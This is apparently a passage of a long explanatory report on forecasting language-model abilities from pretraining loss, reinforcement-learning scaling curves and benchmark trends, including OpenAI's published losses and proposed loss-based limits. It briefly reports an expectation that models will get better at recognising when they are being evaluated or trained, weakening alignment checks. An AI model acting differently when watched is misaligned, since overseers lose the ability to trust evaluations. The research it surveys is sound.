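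The 2026 experiments also suggest that a low-compute ladder is most likely to go wrong at its smallest models, where loss is most sensitive to the learning rate and other hyperparameters. The researchers fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they found no usable law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 did it become accurate. Larger models were much less sensitive. The share of random combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

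If models with equal loss have equal ability, poor tuning of small models should distort the formula that predicts loss but not the curve that converts loss to benchmark scores. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than a well-tuned one, but its score should be correspondingly lower, so it should still fall on the curve. A developer that finds better settings could therefore keep the curve and refit only the loss formula. After a change in the training text, it would have to refit both.

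## Allowing for post-training and inference compute

The score forecasts so far are for a base model. Post-training and inference compute can raise the finished model's scores without changing its pretraining loss. Two models can therefore have almost the same loss but very different abilities, as some of OpenAI's do.

Suppose a base model solves a hard maths problem in one attempt out of 20. Reinforcement learning might raise this to one in two. Chain-of-thought prompting or a calculator might also help. Even without any of these, 20 attempts and a reliable way to check them would produce a correct answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

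How much a base model gains from post-training depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models built using similar pretraining compute. The base models scored close to the best post-trained ones on the MMLU-Pro exam questions, but far below them on difficult maths problems and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Base models trained with more compute often scored below those trained with less, whereas the best post-trained scores rose much more steadily with compute.

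### The reinforcement-learning curve

Reinforcement learning has a scaling law of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate on held-out problems similar to the training problems, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone, which the researchers measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as C grows. The other two parameters describe efficiency. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

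The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Most trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems that software could mark. Every 100 steps, the researchers gave the model 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because the pass rate rises quickly at first and follows the formula only later.

Their largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run stayed close to the curve. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so the team treats 0.02 as the margin of error. A power law fitted to the same 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every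 problem on every attempt.

This test was easier than it looks from the number of GPU-hours. According to the fitted constants, the largest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. If the pass rate started at 0.30 (an assumption), the second 50,000 GPU-hours added only about 0.016 to it, less than the margin of error. The result is good evidence that the pass rate levels off where the formula predicts once most of the gain has happened, but weaker evidence that a forecaster could find the ceiling from the first tenth of a run.

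The formula also assumes that training stays stable. One widely used recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers ran past the length limit. A curve fitted before then would not have predicted this.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) tested extrapolation on tasks the model had not trained on. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, once on maths problems and once on maths with some coding. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and extrapolated them to step 350, nearly double the compute. The extrapolations were reliable for maths and average scores, but less so for coding and planning.

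They also compared the S-curve with a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-curve predicted. It was not clear from the early data which formula would hold, so a forecaster should use both and report the gap between their forecasts.

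### Can the ceiling be known before the run begins?

Khatri's team had to train with each recipe for a while before estimating its ceiling, and the ceilings varied between recipes. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of one early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. The table shows how the fitted constants changed with variations on the team's final recipe.

| Run | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
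|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Same model, longer answers | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Same model, larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer answers slow learning at first but raise the ceiling on the pass rate. If both runs start at a pass rate of 0.30, the formula gives 0.54 for the standard run after 5,000 GPU-hours and only 0.36 for the longer-answer run. After 50,000 GPU-hours the longer-answer run is ahead, at 0.63 against 0.61, so an early comparison would have favored the wrong run.

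Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, asked whether pretraining loss could predict the result of post-training. They used chess because small models can learn it and software can check every move. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out sequences of candidate moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, covering 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

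Most of their runs were too short to reach a plateau, and the team says that the ceiling cannot be identified reliably without runs that do. They instead fitted a straight line:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

As before, L, N and D are the pretraining loss, parameter count and token count. C_ref is a fixed amount of reinforcement-learning compute chosen for comparison. The function f gives the pass rate at C_ref, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in compute.

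Models with lower pretraining loss performed better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and performance was −0.93 at the smallest compute level and −0.99 at the largest, where −1 would mean that a model with lower loss always performed better. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster. For the one model size with enough data to fit the full S-curve, the curve's ceiling also followed pretraining loss.

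Pretraining loss can predict a finished model's score quite well if the rest of the recipe stays the same and the developer has results from earlier reinforcement-learning runs with that recipe. Changing the recipe can change the highest score the model can reach, so a developer cannot reliably predict that limit for a new kind of run before it begins.

Shen's team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on maths text. They took 14 decay branches from a single pretraining run and post-trained each one identically. A developer could do the same during an unfinished run. Suppose branches with losses of 2.20, 2.10 and 2.05 score 30%, 38% and 42% after the same post-training. A straight line through these points would predict 46% for a final loss of 2.00. In the chess experiments a curve fitted better than a line, so a real forecast would need more branches.

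### Does the base model set a limit?

Reinforcement learning might only make a model more consistent at what it can already do. If so, a developer could let the base model attempt each problem many times and treat the problems it solves at least once as an upper limit on what the finished model can solve. The share of problems solved at least once in N attempts is called pass@N.

The number of attempts allowed per problem can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, a base model might have a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while a trained version solves 60% of the problems half the time and the rest never. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30% on average and the base model 1%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solves practically every problem and the trained model only 60%.

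Cheng and colleagues found this reversal on many benchmarks, especially in maths, but not all. On a puzzle called BoxNet, reinforcement learning on maths raised their 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. The base model's success rate, even over 1,024 attempts, would have been too low a limit on what the trained model could solve.

They also compared how the model solved problems before and after training. In 12.7% of the trained model's answers, it used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the base model. That doesn't prove the strategies were new, since a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts 44% of the time. In the chess experiments, training on easy puzzles mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. Training on hard puzzles sometimes promoted correct moves that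 the model had given a probability below 5%, and sometimes reinforced wrong moves.

Improvement on the training tasks is also a poor guide to performance on other tasks. Cheng's team trained models from two families on the same maths problems, and on many tasks outside maths, scores rose for one family and fell for the other.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, took a different approach that requires no training. They collected the scores of 77 published base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a few numbers can summarise all the scores. The researchers calculated these numbers with principal component analysis, which identifies the combinations of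 scores that best distinguish the models.

One number accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on these dimensions, its score y on a harder task follows

ln(y / (1 − y)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

where α and the βs come from a fit to existing models. The left-hand side turns a score between 0 and 1 into an unbounded number, which again gives an S-curve. Within one family, each dimension rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The slope and starting point differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute.

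Suppose only general capability matters for a task, with α = −3 and β₁ = 1. Models with S₁ values of 1 and 2 would score 12% and 27%, and the formula would predict 73% for a model with a value of 4. A developer that has trained only two or three models can still make this forecast because models from other families supply the other points on the curve.

The researchers fitted their laws to the weaker models and predicted the stronger ones. For several tasks known for sudden gains, they fitted 47 models and held out 30, and their predictions were much more accurate than those based on training compute. They also predicted overall scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions instead of giving a single answer. The forecasts for the best models were accurate, and programming scores were especially informative. But those models were only GPT-4 and Claude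 2 on one collection and GPT-4 alone on the other. The inputs were also test scores of models that had already been post-trained, so the method did not predict agent performance from pretraining loss.

Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to GSM8K scores with and without each prompting technique. Chain-of-thought prompting helped capable models much more than weak ones. The benefit of self-consistency, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is used, grew much less with capability. A forecast for a large model would therefore be too low if it added only the points that chain-of-thought gained on small models.

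Ruan's team published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the tasks with sudden gains remained accurate. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) applied the approach to agents. It tested six forecasting methods on 38 existing models, then predicted early 2026 results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. It forecast 54% for agents whose developers had put little work into prompts and tools, and 87% for the best agents. These forecasts might be too low, according to the paper, because they did not allow for growth in inference compute.

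*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) notes that observational scaling laws need models tested on nearly all the same benchmarks, but public records are patchy. In its collection of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, 76.7% of the scores were missing. Its alternative method did better on such data, but the paper describes Ruan's as better suited to predicting a stronger model when only weaker ones are available. That is usually the case when forecasting an unfinished frontier model.

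### Fine-tuning as an early indicator

Observational laws need some models that score above chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, looked for a way to forecast an ability before any model shows it. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher pretraining loss, and so in a weaker model. With more examples, it appeared at an even higher loss.

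They described performance as flat until the loss L falls to a threshold E, and rising in a straight line after that:

performance = a × max(E − L, 0) + b

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples n:

E(n) = k × (ln n)^γ + c

The developer fine-tunes several checkpoints on different numbers of examples and fits both formulas together. It then sets n to the few examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which the model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

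Suppose the ability appears at a loss of 2.11 with 4,000 examples, 2.05 with 1,000 and 1.98 with 250. Each fourfold cut in examples lowers the threshold by about 0.07. If γ is 1, the formula predicts a threshold of about 1.79 for a prompt with six examples. On the formula's logarithmic scale, the step from 250 examples to six is longer than the range the data cover.

Snell's team fitted the formulas to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and tested them against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual one. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked.

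| Task | Compute gap at which the forecast still worked |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 nats is larger than the improvement the 70-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla example got from four times as much training data. This comparison is rough because the two cases use different text and tokenizers. Still, a forecast could count as successful here and be wrong about which of two planned runs would cross the threshold.

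All three Llama 2 models scored below 0.2% on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The researchers also predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because no Llama 2 model of that size existed.

Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be less informative for agents, which have to combine many skills. The method also depends on models with equal loss responding alike to fine-tuning, whatever their size. That was true of the three sizes they tested, and the chess results suggest something similar for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a recent checkpoint of an unfinished run is a useful way for a developer to get early warning of new abilities. If a few hundred examples are enough to bring out an ability, the finished model may well have it without that fine-tuning.

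### Inference compute and tools

A developer can use inference compute for longer answers, more attempts, or several copies of a model working together. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This only helps when the developer can check which answer is correct, for example with a program's tests or a proof checker. Otherwise, the developer has to choose an answer using a method such as self-consistency, which may pick a wrong one.

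The gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning overlap. For the larger chess models, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the first attempt but barely changed it over 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. A forecaster who measured the two gains separately and added them would count some problems twice.

*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out AI research, fitted a curve to performance as a function of running time and the number of subagents, which are copies of the model that work in parallel. The researchers first fitted the curve to agents built on one Gemini model. For a newer Gemini model, they used measurements with only one or two subagents to predict performance with eight, and the prediction explained 92% of the variation. It relied on the assumption that the benefit of adding subagents depended on how the system divided the work, not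 on which model it used. Because the method requires measurements from the newer model, it can extend a test of a finished model but cannot replace one.

### Forecasting a range

The evidence favours forecasting a range of finished models from one base model, with the post-training and inference budgets stated as assumptions. Zhang and colleagues provide a way to set the upper end of that range. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones to estimate the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, their estimate was 83% on IFEval and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions.

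They then fitted these limits to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models within the limit differed from the intended 98% by no more than 2 percentage points. The tests covered only compute levels that the earlier models had reached, so they give little evidence about a run larger than any before it.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how to state such a range. The base model solves 20% of a set of coding problems on its first attempt. Reinforcement learning follows the S-curve with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.7. The model has an equal, nonzero chance of solving each problem in 70% of the set, and no chance of solving the rest. In the last row, tools raise the ceiling to 70% and the share of solvable problems to 85%.

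| Post-training and tools | One attempt | Four attempts with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 52% |
| 10,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning | 40% | 68% |
| 50,000 GPU-hours | 58% | 70% |
| 50,000 GPU-hours and tools | 67% | 85% |

Allowing four attempts adds 32 points to the base model's score but only 12 points after 50,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, because extra attempts and reinforcement learning mainly help with the same problems. Each figure would also need a prediction interval to account for errors in the loss forecast and the fitted curves. Even an error of 5 or 10 points would be small compared with the difference between 20% and 85%, which comes entirely from what the developer does after pretraining.

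If the forecast is meant to warn of danger, the high-budget scenarios matter most, and they may require little compute compared with pretraining. According to Khatri and colleagues, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. A budget based on a developer's previous model could therefore be much too low.

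The range can also become outdated even if the base model doesn't change. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best maths scores at a given pretraining compute kept rising from one period to the next. A developer that releases its model's weights, or keeps improving its post-training, would have to raise the upper end of the forecast as methods improve.

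## Testing the method on OpenAI's published losses

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 of the company's base models, starting with GPT-3.5. Developers typically guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders can use the figures to check whether frontier models with lower losses were more capable when finished, and whether anyone could have forecast particular abilities from the losses.

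OpenAI measured every model on the same fixed snapshot of its own codebase, which it kept out of training. Pachocki's post gives approximate losses for three models and links each to an ability. The last column of the table is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct next tokens.

| Model | Loss | Ability Pachocki links to it | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
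| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning | 40% |
| Unnamed later model | 0.76 | Solving open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| Forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | "Further transformative capabilities" | 50% to 51% |

He also says that major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged as losses fell below 0.8. The average probability of the next token of code thus rose only from 37% for the original ChatGPT to 47% for a model that solves open mathematical problems, and nobody would guess from the 47% figure that a model could solve them.

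Pachocki's account starts earlier, with GPT-2 writing coherent paragraphs and GPT-3 learning tasks from a few examples. OpenAI evaluated those two models on older datasets, so the table doesn't include them. He warns that their loss on code would be a poor measure of their general abilities because of their training data.

### Equal losses, very different abilities

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.8. A forecaster who knew only the two losses would have predicted nearly equal scores and missed the 28-point gain.

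This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues' finding that models with equal loss get similar scores, because they compared base models trained on the same text. The index measures finished models, and OpenAI had changed nearly everything it did after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a speed-up in capabilities to the months when developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and models that reason before answering. One of its four measures, an index based on WeirdML V2, showed no speed-up. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning.

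OpenAI also had reasons not to scale up pretraining for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Continuing the earlier trend would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, or around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model.

GPT-4.5 is the most difficult case for ranking models by loss. It came out in February 2025 with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5, a much later model. Yet Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI's test text is code, so if he is right, GPT-4.5 was not the best finished model for coding despite its unusually low loss on code.

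### The steep fall in 2026

Loss began falling faster with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, excluding OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

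The ratio of 7.1 should be treated with some caution because it depends on where the first line begins. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are 0.08 apart, which is more than the first line falls in three years. If GPT-5.2 is about level with GPT-4, most of the early decline came from that single step. A line starting at GPT-4 would then be nearly flat, and the ratio would be far larger than seven. GPT-4.5 is a reason to think the ratio overstates the speedup, since the first of the 2026 models were partly returning to a loss that OpenAI had already reached a year before. The later fall is still large on any of these readings.

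In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw offers an ordinary explanation for the fall. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, on much more compute than its last big run had used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, in similar terms. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for another large run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation, but considers it the default and faults the METR analysis for leaving it out. OpenAI mostly agrees, attributing the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. It attributes a smaller part to AI doing the research, though it says AI made "meaningful design contributions" to the latest models.

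A forecaster will care more about whether the fall in loss caused the new abilities. Pachocki's best evidence is that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year, and the breakthroughs began when it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. Because the same kind of test was running before and after the upgrade, this is more informative than comparing two models on the benchmarks popular when each came out. But an upgrade usually replaces the post-training as well as the base model, and the post doesn't give the number of problems tried or solved. As thezvi points out, loss and ability would correlate even if neither affected the other, since everything in the field keeps improving.

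OpenAI's benchmark scores did not start improving faster when loss began to fall much more steeply, which they should have done if loss were the main driver of capability. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, finds that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and have not sped up again since. Loss was flat during that speed-up and fell steeply only afterward. Over the whole series, a model's release date would probably have predicted its score better than its loss did.

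Index points have no natural unit, so a steady rise could hide an acceleration in something else. Measures of real work don't clearly show an acceleration either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success inside OpenAI. From June to October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's benchmark had implied. Solving open mathematical problems may depend on the base model in a way that ordinary office and coding work does not.

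OpenAI could settle much of this by applying both old and new post-training to both old and new base models, an experiment that only it can run. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how many of 100 open problems each combination might solve.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 2 | 8 |
| New base model | 6 | 30 |

In this example, the better base model solves 4 more problems with the old post-training and 22 more with the new. There is no single answer to how much of the gain came from lower loss, because each improvement increases the effect of the other. Chess experiments by Shen's team suggest that real models behave somewhat like this, since models that had seen more pretraining text also improved faster under reinforcement learning. Loss therefore probably has a causal role, but the size of its effect in the 2026 models is unknown.

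### The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. He says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier losses.

The forecast's three claims can't all be checked equally well. Whether such a model arrives will be easy to check if OpenAI keeps publishing losses on the same text. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, it would take between 2.7 and 3.6 years. The uncertainty about timing is therefore almost entirely about which rate will hold, and the faster rate is estimated from less than a year of models.

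The claim about abilities is much weaker because it specifies no task, score or deadline. Some impressive new result will almost certainly appear within months of any frontier release, and the claim would count as correct even if that result came entirely from post-training. By contrast, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores was specific enough to be proved wrong, and it was wrong for the easiest problems.

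A better test would begin with tasks that the model with a loss of 0.76 rarely or never solves. For each task, OpenAI would publish the success rate it predicts at a loss of 0.69 and the rate it expects from better post-training alone. It would then apply the same post-training to both base models. The test could still miss an ability that nobody thought to list, which is the kind that worries Pachocki.

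His third claim has attracted less notice. He expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to become better at recognising when someone is evaluating or training them. This claim is easier to test because researchers can measure that awareness on a fixed set of tests as each new model arrives.

The earlier thresholds are also less exact than they look, because OpenAI can observe an ability only in models it has built. If one model has a loss of 0.82 and lacks an ability, and the next has a loss of 0.76 and shows it, the threshold could be anywhere between the two. There may be no threshold at all if the second model also had better post-training. Three such observations are too few to predict what happens at a loss of 0.69.

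### Objections to the measurements

One objection, relayed by thezvi, is that the chart may not correct for a change in tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction, a switch to longer tokens would make the later models look worse than they are.

If the average token in OpenAI's code grew from 4.0 to 4.2 bytes, a later model's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to 0.91 × 4.0/4.2, or 0.87, in GPT-4's tokens. The chart would not show this improvement of 0.04, which is about two years of progress at the slower of METR's two rates. Some of the plateau could therefore be an artifact of longer tokens. The 2026 fall is much harder to explain by a change in token length, because tokens would have had to become about a sixth shorter, and shorter tokens make a model more expensive to run.

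Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on AI and compute, worries more broadly that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured loss. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small sample alone can't account for a fall of 0.15. If the penalties on single tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, 100,000 independent tokens would give a standard error of about 0.005. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the true error would be larger. But every model is tested on the same text, so much of the error cancels in comparisons between them.

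The content of the sample is a more serious problem than its size. A developer that adds code to its training mix will lower its loss on code faster than its other losses. If the snapshot includes code that OpenAI's own models wrote, later models trained on similar output may also predict it unusually well. Either effect would bend the curve with no matching change in general ability. Pachocki responded to the charge of narrowness by saying that he published the numbers OpenAI relies on most to judge its pretraining. That is a decent answer to any suspicion that he picked a flattering dataset, but it doesn't make code representative. Losses on prose, mathematics and other companies' code would help, and if all of them turned downward in early 2026, Ord's concern would be much weaker.

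Even on the right text, average loss can miss an important mistake. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, confidently copies any long enough sequence, there must be another sequence that it copies wrongly. Its loss on that other sequence still approaches zero as the sequence gets longer, because the average spreads the loss from a mistake over more tokens. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 on that token, which adds only 0.0007 to the average over a 10,000-token program, even though the mistake may stop the program from running.

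OpenAI doesn't know the irreducible loss of its test text, which determines how much of the reducible loss a given improvement removes. If the irreducible loss is 0.50, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of its reducible loss. If it is 0.65, the same improvement removes 64%. The compute needed differs even more. If every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.7, as in the earlier example of small runs, the improvement takes about 8 times as much compute with the lower irreducible loss and nearly 700 times as much with the higher one, unless better methods reduce the amount needed.

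Pachocki expects that as loss approaches its irreducible minimum, smaller reductions will bring larger leaps in intelligence. He may be right, but a forecaster needs an estimate of that minimum to use the idea, and scaling-law fits determine it less precisely than their other constants.

### Microsoft's figure and the tokenizer problem

Microsoft soon supplied the first comparable number from another developer. Mustafa Suleyman, its AI chief, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that MAI-2 Base has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation set, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text. Suleyman called that access a special case and suggested that developers may have to report bits per byte in the future.

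The shared test and tokenizer make the losses easier to compare, but the training text still differs, and Lourie's team found that changing the held-out text can reverse which of two training collections looks better. It would be useful to compare the finished MAI-2 and GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks other than code. A large gap would be a second case of models with equal loss but unequal ability, this time from different companies.

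Most developers don't share a tokenizer, and the effect on a loss figure is considerable. Take two models that both report 0.80 nats per token, one averaging 4.0 bytes per token on the test text and the other 4.6:

0.80 ÷ (0.693 × 4.0) = 0.289 bits per byte

0.80 ÷ (0.693 × 4.6) = 0.251 bits per byte

The second model compresses the text 13% better, though the reported losses are identical. A model with the longer tokens that matched the first at 0.289 bits per byte would have a reported loss of 0.92. The tokenizer alone would therefore raise the loss by roughly the difference between GPT-4 and the models of 2026 on OpenAI's scale.

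This matters for any limit set in nats per token, because a developer could stay above a limit of 0.80 by adopting longer tokens while its model went on improving. A limit in bits per byte would prevent this, although Schaeffer and Koyejo showed that tokenizers affect bits per byte too. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy propose a measure that adjusts for tokenization. Meta's Llama Scout did substantially worse on this measure than models with far fewer active parameters, so a corrected loss can at least identify a model that is weaker than its size suggests.

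### Proposed limits and the response

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development, based on perplexity and other measurements, with further limits to follow. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and challenge the safety arguments for them by the time anyone first uses them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not specify the first limit or a date.

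Pachocki favors limiting loss rather than compute because he thinks AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up. Better methods lower the loss a developer can reach with the same compute, so a compute limit would gradually permit stronger models and a loss limit would not. However, a loss limit would not capture gains made after pretraining. Under a limit based on loss alone, OpenAI could have gone from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 without coming noticeably closer to the limit, which is presumably why Pachocki mentions other measurements.

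Staff at METR mostly welcomed the publication. Ajeya Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and to base limits on, and hoped other companies would follow. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that it was exactly the right metric but thought it was much better than compute alone, because gains in compute efficiency are a large part of faster AI research. Neither endorsed a particular limit.

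Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. He connected it to the White House Accord, under which developers had agreed to set safety standards. Microsoft backed the transparency initiative and said it would keep sharing its pretraining progress on a common test set. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score doesn't prove accuracy.

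Anthropic had published no losses when thezvi wrote on 30 November. He says the company prefers capability tests but has not named a specific alternative metric. Nathan Calvin, another commentator, suspects that METR has already seen Anthropic's figures, though he says he has no inside information. His suspicion concerns METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Calvin replies that the numbers can't be that sensitive, because OpenAI chose to publish its own.

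There may also be a legal reason for the silence. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public, and thezvi explains that it was in a quiet period until 14 December and that releasing a new technical metric during that time could raise the question of why the prospectus had left it out. The prospectus states that the chief executive's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

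## Forecasting hazardous capabilities

A developer deciding how to secure an unfinished model needs to know whether the finished model could contribute to severe harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. The developer can try to forecast scores on tests of those abilities as it would for mathematics or coding, but this is harder because hazard tests are small, they often require long chains of actions, and general loss is a poor guide to specialised knowledge. Even an accurate forecast of the score would not show how much the model would help someone trying to cause harm.

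### Small tests and long chains of steps

Experts have to write and check realistic hazard tests by hand, so the hardest tests have few tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) describes a suite of cyber tasks, only six of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. A model with an 80% chance of solving each of those would have a 26% chance of solving all six. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a model's true success rate on such tasks is above 80%.

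An attack may also need many steps to succeed in a row. One of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing whole attacks, has 32 steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, the model completes the attack with probability s³².

| Success per step | Completion of 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A forecast success rate of 96% per step implies a completion rate of 27%. If the true success rate is 98%, the forecast is off by only 2 percentage points per step, but the completion rate is almost twice as high as predicted.

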